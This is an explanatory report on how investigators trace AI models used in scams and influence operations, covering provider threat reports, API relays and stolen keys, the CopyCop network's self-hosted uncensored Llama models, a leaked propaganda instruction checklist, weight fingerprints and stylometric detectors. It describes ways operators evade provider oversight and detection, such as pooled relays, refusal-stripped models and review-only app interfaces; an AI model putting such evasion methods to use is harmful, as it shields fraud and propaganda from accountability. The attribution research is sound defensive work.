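OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (31 July 2026) describes a network that likely operated in or around Poipet, a Cambodian border city. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. The network ran investment, romance and gambling scams, and also impersonated police officers to demand fines. OpenAI could link these schemes through the user accounts behind them, whereas police comparing complaints might not have connected them, because victims would have described very different crimes.

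The users also kept records of employees' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines, and some conversations referred to apparent detention and attempts to escape. This complicates attribution at the operator level, because the person who typed a prompt may be a victim of trafficking, while the people who profit never use the account. OpenAI said it could not determine the circumstances of any individual.

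Workers freed from scam compounds can name the AI tools they used. Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) includes a Reuters interview with Okindo, a freed Kenyan worker who had posed as a wealthy investor to approach American estate agents. Reuters could not verify all of his story, but an anti-trafficking group confirmed that he was among several Kenyans freed from compounds, and about a dozen other forced labourers gave broadly similar accounts. Such testimony can connect a model to a scam without access to the provider's logs, but workers know only the name shown on the screen, and some tools show a name other than that of the underlying model.

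### Anthropic's fraud cases

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a Telegram bot for romance scammers that had over 10,000 monthly users. The bot offered several AI models and advertised Claude as the one with "high EQ" (emotional intelligence). Anthropic says the lead came from an independent researcher.

The fraud blog Frank on Fraud (2025) had described the service, known as Super-AI, from the outside. Anyone could read users' requests on the service's Telegram channel, where scammers asked for compliments for a target or a picture to show that they had been in hospital. Outsiders rarely see prompts, and even here they had to rely on the seller's claims about which models produced the answers.

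The August 2025 report also mentions someone who used Claude to build a service selling synthetic identities, which are personal details for people who do not exist. Anthropic published almost nothing else about the case. The list of tactics beside the entry repeats the list for a different case, a store selling stolen credit cards.

Anthropic's newer evidence, from September 2026, is far more detailed. A Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted over 4,700 AI personas, at least 25,000 people talking to them and about 2.36 million messages. Users in the United States bought in-app coins to keep matching and chatting. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make live video calls and follow users on social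 media to make the apps seem authentic.

The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single exchange showed how the studio made its money. Anthropic also had developer documentation, perhaps because the studio wrote its software with Claude. The documentation described an interface that became active only while Apple or Google was reviewing an app. This is better evidence of intent than flirtatious messages, which a legal companion app might also produce.

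Claude did only part of the work. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for the paid workers, and an image-editing model made the avatars. Anthropic told the other providers what it had found and gave Apple and Google details of the apps' publishers. App store operators may know more than model providers about who collects the money, especially in this case, because most of the studio's Claude accounts came through Chinese resellers. Anthropic did find some accounts held directly by the studio's employees.

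### Tools, resellers and stolen access

A provider identifies its API customers by their keys, the secret codes their software sends with each request. If a scammer uses a translation app that calls a model, the key may belong to the app's developer. If the developer buys access from a reseller, the key may belong to the reseller, or to someone the reseller stole it from. The scammer is then two or three steps away from the name on the account.

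Outsiders can sometimes start from the software that scammers use. For *Deceptive by Design* (2026), the American non-profit C4ADS worked with the Associated Press to interview scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines, then downloaded some of the tools they used and read the code. One tool, KT Smart Translation, had a role-play chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 and a separate chatbot running on Gemini. CloudSeven, which managers used to monitor their workers' screens, could call more than 20 models and model providers.

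Code like CloudSeven's proves that a tool can call a model, but it doesn't prove that the tool did so in a particular fraud. A manager could choose between versions of Claude, or switch to another AI company after a ban. C4ADS could see that a third tool, SCRM Champion, called OpenAI's service, but encryption hid which models it used. As for who made the tools, C4ADS connected two of them to a company in Singapore, but the firm that supposedly owned KT was not in Singapore's company register.

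Some sellers deliberately hide which model their product uses. TechAfrica News (2026) reports that Google found Xanthorox, sold to criminals as an independent AI, relied on commercial models. Anyone who believed the advertising would have looked for a model that did not exist, while commercial providers might have held the relevant records.

Many resellers run relays, which accept requests from the reseller's customers and forward them to a provider. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, examined five open-source programs for running relays and found that none gave each customer a separate credential with the provider by default. The provider may therefore see hundreds of people as one customer. The relay can tell them apart because it has to authenticate and bill them.

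Anthropic found an account that seemed to have one user but served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a matter of days. The registration details were of little use because the email address was randomly generated. But Anthropic could pick out one customer's session, about an hour long, because that person was drafting a grant application for a state-associated laboratory. A scammer might be just as easy to separate from the other customers of a relay like this one if they name a victim or a fake company, but not if they only translate greetings such as "good morning, dear".

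Police who wanted the relay's own records would first have to find its owner. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers through the code published with academic papers. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of them, and four of the 17 had closed before the paper was written. These resellers served researchers, so the ones that scammers use may well be harder to trace.

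The researchers also tested whether customers received the model they paid for. They sent questions to 24 endpoints (a particular model at a particular reseller) across three of the services and compared the answers with known models' response patterns. Eleven failed. More recently, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 relays offering GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 with the official services. Answers differed detectably at seven of the ten cheaper relays and two of the other ten. A relay can cause such differences by changing the instructions or settings as well as by swapping the model, so Wu and colleagues do not claim to know which model answered.

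An AI developer can also substitute another company's model for its own. Anthropic reports that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, silently forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days. If a scammer's requests were among them, Anthropic would have held records of those requests without knowing who the scammer was.

When access is stolen, the account is in another victim's name. One of the hackers who used a stolen Anthropic key was also building a shop for stolen payment cards, disguised as a French police website. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access* (2026) describes a simpler method, in which malware copies a login session from someone's computer so a thief can use the account without a password. Microsoft has gone to court over stolen access to its AI service.

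Providers can look for the intermediaries. In May 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group described hackers who pooled Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind one relay, and suggested that providers analyse such services' network infrastructure. C4ADS recommends checking developers' identities before giving them API access. Either measure could expose a relay or a tool's developer, but a provider would still need the intermediary's customer records to trace the scammer.

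### Cloned voices and face-swapped video

Some victims ask to hear or see the person they are writing to. The dating-app studio hired people for this, but other scammers disguise themselves with software. Frank on Fraud's *How ChatGPT Helps Scammers Execute Killer Fraud Schemes* names Haotian AI, a face-swapping program for video calls with victims. A chatbot's provider may see only the preparation for such calls. For example, users in "Silver Lining Playbook" asked ChatGPT for guidance on face-swapping software, but OpenAI could not tell from its logs whether they went on to use any.

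In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Hong Kong police said that everyone else on the call was fake. The employee sent HK$200 million (about $25 million) to five local bank accounts in 15 transfers. Banks can trace transfers like these from one account to the next and identify whoever opened the accounts, though that person may be a "mule" who lent or sold their details. But payment records don't show which software produced the faces.

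A phone call often passes through several carriers, and each can look up which carrier it received the call from. Investigators can use these records to trace the call back even if the caller's number is false, as they did with the 2024 New Hampshire robocall that imitated Joe Biden. This helps much less when a scammer calls over WhatsApp or Telegram, because the carriers have no call to trace, though the app's owner may have account and connection records.

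When a scammer uses a cloned voice on a call, the voice-cloning company is in the best position to identify the account that made it. Customers upload a sample of someone's voice and supply the words to be spoken. If the company keeps both, it can compare them with a recording of the call, but many victims will not have made one. If the scammer cloned the voice with software on their own computer, no company has logs to search.

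Without such logs, investigators may be unable to tell even whether AI was involved. Google's analysts studied a video from a pro-Russian campaign, Operation Overload, that falsely attributed statements to a real journalist. The voice matched the journalist's so closely that the analysts suspected cloning, but they did not identify the tool.

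## How can outsiders trace a campaign that runs its own open model?

When an operator self-hosts an open-weight model, no AI provider holds the prompts, so investigators have to rely on the published text, the websites and servers around it, and whatever the operator reveals elsewhere. CopyCop, a network of fake news sites that belongs to a Russian influence operation called Storm-1516, is an example of how much investigators can learn from that evidence.

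### CopyCop and Storm-1516

Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for an operation that has been active since at least August 2023. It invents scandals about politicians, supports them with deepfakes, forged documents or hired actors, and spreads them through paid influencers and foreign news outlets. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) lists the 2024 American election and the 2025 Moldovan and German elections among the operation's targets. In July 2026, DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) still described it as one of the most active Russian operations.

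CopyCop's sites pose as local newspapers, political parties and fact-checkers. The threat intelligence company Recorded Future first reported on the network in May 2024. Six weeks later, *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024), by the company's research team, Insikt Group, counted over 120 new sites.

Investigators linked CopyCop to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Moscow, mainly through web hosting records, which would be equally good evidence if people had written every article. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign manipulation online, presented much of the evidence in a May 2025 report from its parent body, the SGDSN. It started from websites that Dougan openly claimed as his own, including badvolf.com. A fake French news site shared a network address with at least eleven other sites linked to him.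 By 25 March 2025, VIGINUM had connected at least 293 sites to the network through similarities in how they were registered, configured and run.

The network's invented stories are also more harmful than its AI-written articles. Insikt Group's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes 35 American-themed sites, all registered on 29 January 2025. Only six had carried the invented stories or attracted any mention on social media. The other 29 ran news that a model had rewritten from real outlets, which makes a site look established by the time the operators need it. Insikt Group thinks a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE), probably prepared the targeted stories, and Dougan made some himself. Identifying the language model would therefore mostly reveal what wrote the filler articles.

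### The move to a private server

In mid-2023, Dougan told the CGE's director, Valery Korovin, that he was using AI to fill a site called DC Weekly with translated Russian articles. By spring 2024 his sites were having trouble accessing Western AI systems, and he began asking for money to build his own AI server to generate content. It was running by that summer. This account comes from more than 150 Russian documents that a European intelligence service showed to the *Washington Post*, whose story the Sun Journal republished. Dougan denied running the sites and said someone must have fabricated the documents.

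The American government gave a similar account when it sanctioned the CGE and Korovin on 31 December 2024. The US Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia* states that the CGE built the server to avoid foreign hosting companies that would block it, and that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, helped pay for the server and the rent on the apartment that housed it. More recently, The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks* reported on a Bloomberg investigation that cited Ukrainian intelligence research. According to that research, the GRU's Unit 29155 financed the servers and AI tools that made the network's videos.

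These accounts agree, but they may not be independent because intelligence services share material. VIGINUM was more careful. It confirmed Dougan's link to CopyCop, but not the direct involvement of the CGE, Unit 29155 or Yury Khoroshenky, the officer said to have coordinated the work.

It did find some support for the documents, which give Khoroshenky's surname as Khoroshevsky and describe him as the CGE's deputy director. The programme of an October 2022 conference in Moscow lists a man with that surname and title, alongside Dougan and Korovin. The listing doesn't show that the man worked for the GRU.

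Researchers also disagree about the operation's origins. Microsoft considers Storm-1516 a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency, the "troll factory" that Yevgeny Prigozhin founded. Insikt Group (2024) had found no evidence for a similar link that the *New York Times* reported. VIGINUM found that Storm-1516 and Prigozhin's former network had coordinated at least twice. In October 2023, for example, Storm-1516 spread a fake testimony that drew attention to a website the network had registered ten days earlier.

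VIGINUM's only comment on the use of AI was that the sites mainly ran press articles reworded with generative AI tools. It did not name a model or provider.

### The evidence for Llama 3

In September 2025, Insikt Group concluded that CopyCop was very likely using self-hosted, "uncensored" models based on Llama 3, an open-weight family from Meta. Uncensored models have been altered so that they no longer refuse requests.

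Some of the evidence came from the sites themselves. On 19 February 2025, a site called Bayou City published model output offering to rewrite a text "within my knowledge cutoff of January 2023". The site also published output requesting clarification of instructions the model could not interpret.

Dougan supplied more evidence by talking about his work. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that Western models were poor at promoting Russian news. He mentioned an uncensored version of Llama and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles he could use to fine-tune models, or train them further. Later that year he showed a French television crew a script containing a function called "restart_ollama". Ollama is a program for running models on one's own machine. Insikt Group also found a login page for Open WebUI, a chat interface often used with models run this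 way, on a domain tied to Dougan.

Insikt Group then looked for a model that fitted, and chose Dolphin and Lexi, the two most popular uncensored versions of the smallest Llama 3 model. It is less confident in its answers to more specific questions.

| Question | Insikt Group's finding | Stated likelihood | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI or human? | A model rewrote real news articles | Almost certain | Model replies left in published articles |
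| Self-hosted? | Yes, and uncensored | Very likely | Dougan's statements, the script and the login page |
| Which exact model? | Dolphin or Lexi | Likely; elsewhere only "potentially" | Knowledge cutoff, Dougan's mention of Llama, popularity |
| Which operator? | Dougan | Very likely | Shared servers and registrations |

There is good evidence of self-hosting, since the script, the login page and Dougan's remarks all suggest it and the documents describe such a server. The evidence that the model was Dolphin or Lexi is much weaker. A model's popularity is a reason to test it first, but it is weak evidence of what one particular person installed.

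The knowledge cutoff is also a poor clue, since models often misstate their own. Insikt Group gives March 2023 as the cutoff for Llama 3.1 8B, but Meta gives December 2023, and the March date belongs to the older Llama 3 8B. The error matters little here because Dolphin and Lexi both derive from the older model. But the stated cutoff of "January 2023" matches neither date. A user of Ollama can also switch models by changing one name in a script, so a clue from an American-themed site in February may not hold for a French one in November.

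Insikt Group also says its evidence corroborates the *Washington Post*'s findings about self-hosted Llama 3 models. The Sun Journal's version of the *Post*'s story describes the server and the AI generator but never mentions Llama. The documents support the existence of a private AI server, but identifying the model as Llama 3 depends on Insikt Group's own evidence.

### Leaked instructions

In *Propaganda Forensics*, a group of French researchers (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) searched systematically for the stray replies on CopyCop's sites. They collected 2,646 French articles from 84 of the sites, dating from December 2024 to December 2025, and compared them with 2,385 human-written articles on similar subjects from the newspaper group SIPA Ouest-France. The sites were already going offline, so the researchers saved whatever they could still reach.

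They used an AI model, Qwen3.6, to look for leaked instructions, meaning traces of the prompt or of the model's reply to it that had ended up in an article. It found at least one on 50 of the 84 sites. The leaks fell into three categories, and the model gave each flagged article only one label:

- In 115 articles, the writing model commented on its task, for instance by noting that the original did not mention Emmanuel Macron.
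- In 81, it adopted a persona, usually that of an expert with over 30 years of experience. Most of these came from a single site.
- In 42, English appeared in text meant for French readers.

That makes 238 articles, or about 9% of the collection. The figure is approximate because the researchers did not check Qwen's labels against human ones. Some of the English may also have an innocent source. One of their examples, "get the latest posts sent to your email", is standard wording from a common plug-in for WordPress, the publishing software that many CopyCop sites use. The comments on the task are much better evidence, since a human journalist has no reason to report whether an instruction was "applicable".

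The most revealing leak is a checklist at the top of an article about Jeffrey Epstein, which lists ten instructions and describes how the model followed each one. The model had to extract the article, rewrite it in French, make it different while keeping the substance, and avoid mentioning other media. It also had to condemn Macron, Volodymyr Zelensky and Ukraine's military leadership, speak well of Vladimir Putin, dwell on France's economic problems if the original raised them, and leave out anyone the original did not mention.

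Like the prompts in a provider's logs, these instructions show the operators' intent. The finished article might not, because a sincere writer could also criticise Macron and praise Putin. The condition about the French economy suggests that the operators used one template for many source articles, since nobody would write it specifically for a piece about Epstein. The model also named some of the outlets it had removed, including *Le Point* and *Britannica*, which could help an investigator find the original article.

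One checklist can prove only so much, because it is the model's summary of the instructions and may not reproduce their wording. Icard and colleagues argue that the operators used the same specification across the collection, and tested this by looking for its expected effects. About 11% of sentences in the campaign's articles contained quotations, compared with 32% in the newspaper articles, which fits the instruction not to mention other media. The campaign's articles also scored higher for subjectivity and negativity. The instructions would produce these differences, but human propagandists also quote less and write more negatively. The 115 comments on the task are stronger evidence of a shared procedure, particularly where they mention the same targets.

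The researchers also measured how much text the articles shared. After removing duplicates, they found that nearly 10% of the campaign's articles shared more than half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% of the newspaper articles. They treat this overlap as a second sign of AI generation. It may be better evidence of a common operator, because a model that writes the same story twice will usually vary the wording. Shared whole sentences suggest that a person or software reused finished text on several sites.

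The leaks don't include the name of any model, but they show that self-hosting has a drawback for the operator. Insikt Group points out that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions. CopyCop's operators apparently struggled to get output in a format their software could handle, and nobody checked the articles before they went online.

### The rewriting test

Icard and colleagues also tried to test the attribution to Llama 3 directly. They used RAIDAR, a method for detecting AI text that Chengzhi Mao and others devised in 2024. Researchers have a model rewrite a passage and measure how much the wording changes. In theory, the model will alter AI text less than human text, because AI text is already close to what the model would produce.

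The measure is the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. The researchers converted it into a similarity score:

similarity = 1 − (Levenshtein distance ÷ length of the longer text)

Identical texts score 1. Suppose the original is "The town is angry" and the model returns "The town was angry". The distance is two edits and the longer version has 18 characters, including spaces, so the score is 1 − 2/18, or about 0.89. If the model returns "The town is furious", the distance is seven edits and the longer version has 19 characters, so the score is 1 − 7/19, or about 0.63.

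The researchers had seven models rewrite every article in both collections seven times, using prompts such as "Polish this text in French", and averaged the scores. This took about 670 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors. The researchers understood three of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, Dolphin and Lexi, to be Insikt Group's candidates. No one had suspected the other four, which were Mistral 7B, Zephyr, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.

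All three Llama models, Mistral and Zephyr changed the campaign's articles less than the newspaper articles, as the theory predicts. Mistral showed the largest difference. Gemma changed the campaign's articles more than the newspaper articles. Qwen showed no significant difference under the strict threshold the researchers used to account for running seven tests.

Icard and colleagues conclude that the results support Insikt Group's attribution to the Llama 3 family but may also implicate Mistral's models. The results fit the use of Llama, but they would also fit many other explanations. If a model edits all AI text lightly, it will edit the campaign's articles lightly whichever model wrote them. To single out Llama, the experiment would have to show that Llama models edit their own family's writing differently from other models' writing. It couldn't check this because it included no articles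 known to come from a particular model. If the size of the difference indicated authorship, Mistral would be the best candidate.

The five positive results also come from only two model families, because Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of Mistral. All seven candidate models are small, with between seven and nine billion parameters, and came out in 2023 and 2024, while the articles run to the end of 2025. If the operators switched to a newer or larger model, it was not among the candidates, and the test could only have pointed to something else.

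Differences in content between the two collections also complicate the comparison. The newspaper articles have nearly three times the share of quoted sentences, and they contain more names and fewer opinions. A model might rewrite a vague opinion piece less than a detailed local report even if people had written both. The researchers acknowledge that their comparison doesn't separate the effect of AI authorship from the effects of propagandist intent and different outlets, though they say this mainly about the style measurements.

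The effect was also small, since the collection an article came from accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores by the researchers' measure. With some 5,000 articles, even a slight average difference is statistically significant, but it would help little in judging a single article.

The test is somewhat better evidence that some model wrote the articles. Five models behaved as the theory predicts for AI text, and the leaks independently show that AI was involved. But Gemma's result does not fit the theory, under which it too should have changed AI text less.

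The leaked checklist makes a better experiment possible. Researchers could give the ten instructions and the same newspaper articles to many different models, then check whether the rewriting test correctly identifies which model wrote each version. They could also see which models tend to finish with a checklist or slip into English in the same places. Icard and colleagues suggest that such habits may identify the exact model more efficiently. Classifiers that learn a model's style from examples would also need text of known origin.

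### China's "cyber special operations"

Outsiders had to infer CopyCop's model from thousands of articles. In the Chinese case, OpenAI learned about the models from a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement, who mentioned local tests of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 in status reports on "cyber special operations". However, OpenAI could connect almost no text to those models.

The reports contained many details that OpenAI could check. One said that the province had 300 people working on influence operations. Another described a website, called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall", that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents. That phrase is so unusual that its appearance in the logo of another site, revealscum.com, is unlikely to be a coincidence. In 2024, OpenAI had linked revealscum.com to Spamouflage, a Chinese influence operation that Meta had attributed in 2023 to people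 associated with Chinese law enforcement.

A hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", from the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, provided another link. One X account that used it in November 2025 had spent part of January 2025 insulting the dissident known as Teacher Li and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. The user's reports listed both as targets.

These matches are good evidence that the user knew about real operations, but much weaker evidence about the models. Teams that experiment with a model may never publish anything it writes, and an official reporting to superiors may want to seem up to date. OpenAI could not confirm the claim, though it had previously found other users in China who wanted to use open-weight models to monitor social media and write phishing emails.

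The list of models also looks incomplete. The only other model in that report was YOLOv8, which recognises objects in pictures. OpenAI found five cartoons mocking Takaichi on one account on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, and four were labelled as AI-generated. They did not appear to come from OpenAI's models, and none of the three models in the report generates images. If the account belonged to the operation, its operators must have used at least one other tool.

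An operator who also used DeepSeek for the paperwork would have left no such record with OpenAI, so investigators can't count on this kind of evidence.

### Fingerprints in a model's weights

A model's weights, or parameters, can identify it. Fine-tuning a model such as Llama 3 8B, which has about eight billion weights, usually changes them only slightly, while a model that another company trains from scratch has entirely different ones. An investigator with a copy of an unknown model could compare its weights with Llama's. A strong correlation would show that one model derived from the other, even if the operator had renamed the file or trained the model further on articles from TASS.

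This kind of fingerprint generally survives ordinary fine-tuning, but extensive retraining weakens it. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can also rearrange the weights without changing its output, though some comparison methods account for this. If the operator has not altered the model, the investigator only needs to check whether the file is identical to a public one.

A developer can also plant a fingerprint, for example by training the model to give a particular reply to a meaningless phrase that only the developer knows. Anyone who knows the phrase can then test a suspected copy by sending it the phrase, without seeing the weights. Light fine-tuning often leaves the response intact, because the new training data is unrelated to the phrase. Heavier training, or merging the model with another, can remove it. If a version such as Dolphin inherited a fingerprint from Llama, the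 test would identify the family but not the version.

Neither kind leaves a signal in published articles, as a watermark would. Comparing weights requires the model file, and a planted fingerprint shows only when someone enters the right phrase, which CopyCop's operators would have no reason to do. Investigators would need to seize the server, obtain a copy of its contents or get permission to query it. Somebody may have been running a model behind the login page that Insikt Group found, but outsiders could not get past that page without breaking in.

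A planted fingerprint could be more useful against scams in which a chatbot talks to the victims, as in "Date Bait". An investigator posing as a victim could send the chatbot the secret phrase and see whether it gave the expected reply. This would work only if the model's developer had planted a fingerprint and the scammers' software passed the message to the model unchanged.

### What hosting companies and model libraries could see

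A campaign that generates articles on a private AI server still has to publish them on the public internet. Insikt Group concluded that the 35 American-themed sites were almost certainly on a single server at Linode, a hosting service owned by the American company Akamai. Most of them used Cloudflare, which hides a site's network address from visitors. The operators registered clusters of French sites with at least 43 throwaway email addresses from Gmail, Proton Mail and Zoho Mail.

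Each of these companies may hold records that researchers lack, such as payment details, recovery addresses, or login times and locations. The web host's logs may also show which machine uploaded the articles. If software on the AI server posted them directly, those logs could contain the server's network address, but the operators could have sent the articles through another machine first. The logs would not contain the prompts.

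A company that rents out computers for running AI can see who rents a machine, when it is busy and what it connects to, though it does not normally look at what customers run on it. With a court order, it might be able to preserve the disk, including the model and any saved prompts. A company that offers an open-weight model as a ready-made service may keep the prompts, much as OpenAI does. But no such company is involved when the server is in an apartment, like the one the US Department of the Treasury describes. The internet provider would see the traffic only in encrypted form, and if the apartment is in Moscow, foreign investigators can't expect the provider's help.

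Even when a foreign company can help, operators can adapt. VIGINUM observed that from January 2024 the operators used Cloudflare more and stopped making mistakes that public reports had described. They also gave nearly every site a different design, probably to make the network harder to detect.

The libraries that distribute open-weight models, such as Hugging Face, the largest, and Ollama's own library, can also log the network addresses that download a file and, where users have to sign in, their accounts. A download of Dolphin from an address that Dougan was known to use would support Insikt Group's attribution. But the operator needs to download the file only once, perhaps through a VPN, and can then copy it to other machines. Without an address to search for, the library would have only a long list of people who had downloaded a popular model.

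## Can writing style identify the model?

When no provider holds the prompts and nobody can access the operator's server, the published text may be the only trace of the model. Stylometry means inferring who or what wrote a text from measurable habits of style. In 1964, Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace compared how often Alexander Hamilton and James Madison used common words to work out which of them had written the disputed *Federalist Papers*. In 2020, Adaku Uchendu and colleagues posed a similar problem for language models, asking which of several candidate models had generated a given text.

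Models write in different styles because developers train them on different text and then reward different kinds of answer. One developer may reward cautious claims, for example, and another vivid description.

A classifier learns these habits from texts whose source is known. A simple one counts features such as dashes, hedging words and one-line paragraphs, and learns how strongly each feature is associated with each lab. Suppose the weighted counts for a new article add up to 2 for Lab A and 1 for Lab B. The classifier raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. This gives Lab A a probability of e² ÷ (e² + e), or about 73%, and Lab B about 27%. More advanced classifiers use neural networks, which learn the features from the texts as well.

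Those two probabilities add to 100% regardless of the article's source. If the article came from Lab C, the classifier would still choose A or B, unless its designers had given it a way to reject both. Asking for the source without a list of candidates avoids this problem, but the detector can then name only labs and models it has information about.

### Choosing from a list

*Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes ATLAS, a classifier that chooses between five model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. The researchers trained five variants of one small language model, each on text from one family. Each variant calculates a probability for every token in an article, given the tokens before it. ATLAS then picks the family whose variant predicted the article best.

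ATLAS also limits how much any one token can count, because a few unusual tokens could otherwise decide the result. If the Claude variant gives a token a probability of 10% and the GPT variant gives it 5%, GPT's score for that token is 5 ÷ 10, or 0.5. Claude's would be 2, but ATLAS caps it at 1. It then averages the scores over the whole text.

ATLAS identified the right model family for 99.7% of texts like those in its training data, compared with 20% for random guessing. Accuracy was still 98.0% when the models wrote on unfamiliar kinds of subject under a persona prompt, which tells a model what sort of person to write as. It fell to 84.3% on newer versions of the same models, and to 74.3% when the subjects, prompts and versions all changed. The best rival method scored 65.3% in that last test.

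So a classifier goes out of date as developers release new models, but retraining one may not take much data. With 1,000 training texts per family instead of about 30,000, ATLAS still reached 80.1% on newer versions, and an investigator with access to the models could generate that many texts.

### Human or AI?

General-purpose chatbots used to be poor at recognising AI text, but they have improved quickly. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one document at a time and asked who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas. GPT-4o, from 2024, got both answers right 27% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, got both right 91% of the time.

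In a larger test, with 36,427 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the texts that were entirely AI-generated. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts by people. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, also recognised 97% and flagged none of the human texts. (One of the researchers works for the company that makes Pangram, but it gains little from a finding that ordinary chatbots can match its product.)

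These figures somewhat overstate how well the detectors work in practice, because operators often use a model to polish or rewrite something a person wrote. On documents with human ideas and AI prose, Fable 5.2 detected the AI prose only 81% of the time. Some misses are understandable, since the researchers counted even very light edits as AI prose. In one dataset, the lightest edits typically changed only 2% of the words.

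False alarms also rose on recent news. Desai and colleagues collected 812 articles from November 2026 that Pangram judged to be human-written. Four leading closed models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of them as AI, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, flagged 20.6%. Nobody knows for certain who wrote these articles, so some of the flags may have been correct.

### Naming the lab without a list

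The same researchers then tested whether AI models could identify which model had written a text. They had 34 models from 11 labs write short stories, news articles and op-eds from the same 25 prompts in each genre, which gave them 2,542 texts. The origin of these texts was known, unlike in the rewriting test on CopyCop. Five models served as detectors. Given a single text and no list of candidates, web access or other tools, each had to name the developer, model family and version.

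| Detector | Right lab, texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Right lab, texts from the other eight labs | Right lab, all texts | Right exact model, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 59.9% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 49.7% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 44.8% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 22.6% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |

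The three best detectors could tell the big three labs' texts apart almost perfectly. None of them was more accurate on its own lab's texts than on its rivals', so they weren't doing this by recognising their own writing. GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" for nearly everything.

Naming the exact model was much harder, and accuracy depended on how long the model had been public. Fable 5.2 correctly identified the model for 64% of texts by the three oldest models, which came out before mid-2025. For models released in 2026, it was correct on one text out of 1,792. The best detectors usually named an older model from the same lab instead. Their training data probably contains little or no writing by the newest models, so this method is weakest on the models that operators are most likely to have just adopted.

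Attribution by writing style may work better when an operator still self-hosts an old model. The ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement mentioned local tests of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Fable 5.2 named Alibaba as the developer for 87% of texts by the largest Qwen2.5 model, but for none by the much newer Qwen3.8 Max.

The table shows how often a detector recognises text from a given lab, but an investigator with an unknown text needs to know how often the detector's answer is right. When Fable 5.2 attributed a text to Anthropic, it was right only 51% of the time, and when it attributed one to OpenAI, 39%. It wrongly attributed most of the texts by xAI and MiniMax to those two labs, along with about half of those by Zhipu and over a third of those by Moonshot. When it named one of the eight smaller labs, it was right 79% of the time. These percentages depend on the mix of texts, and those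 for Anthropic and OpenAI would be higher if most of the texts came from ChatGPT and Claude.

### What the detectors notice

Desai and colleagues also asked each detector to explain its answers and looked for traits it cited much more often for one lab than for the others. The three best detectors described the big labs in similar ways.

| Lab | Content and tone | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hedges its claims; points out gaps instead of inventing details; uses aphorisms | Curly quotation marks; no comma before the final "and" in a list |
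| Anthropic | Treats opposing views charitably; dry wit; quiet endings | Spaces around dashes |
| Google | Piles up adjectives, intensifiers and clichés; invents named sources and quotes in news | A mixture of curly and straight quotation marks |

A model's stated reasons may differ from what produced its answer. Their agreement gives some support to these profiles, but many of the traits could easily disappear in a real campaign. OpenAI found operators who removed dashes before publishing. WordPress, which many CopyCop sites use, normally turns straight quotation marks into curly ones automatically. And a model that has to condemn Emmanuel Macron, as CopyCop's did, has little chance to treat opposing views charitably.

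### Distillation and shared style

A model trained on another model's outputs, a practice called distillation, can pick up that model's style. This may explain some of the most consistent errors in the experiment. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. They attributed most texts by xAI's Grok 4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and two MiniMax models to GPT.

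Public reports of distillation fit this pattern fairly well. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and Zhipu of distilling Claude. Elon Musk testified that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and a US government advisory says that Alibaba and MiniMax distilled GPT-5. The match is imperfect, because Anthropic has also accused Alibaba and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and the detectors mostly mistook those two companies' newest models for GPT.

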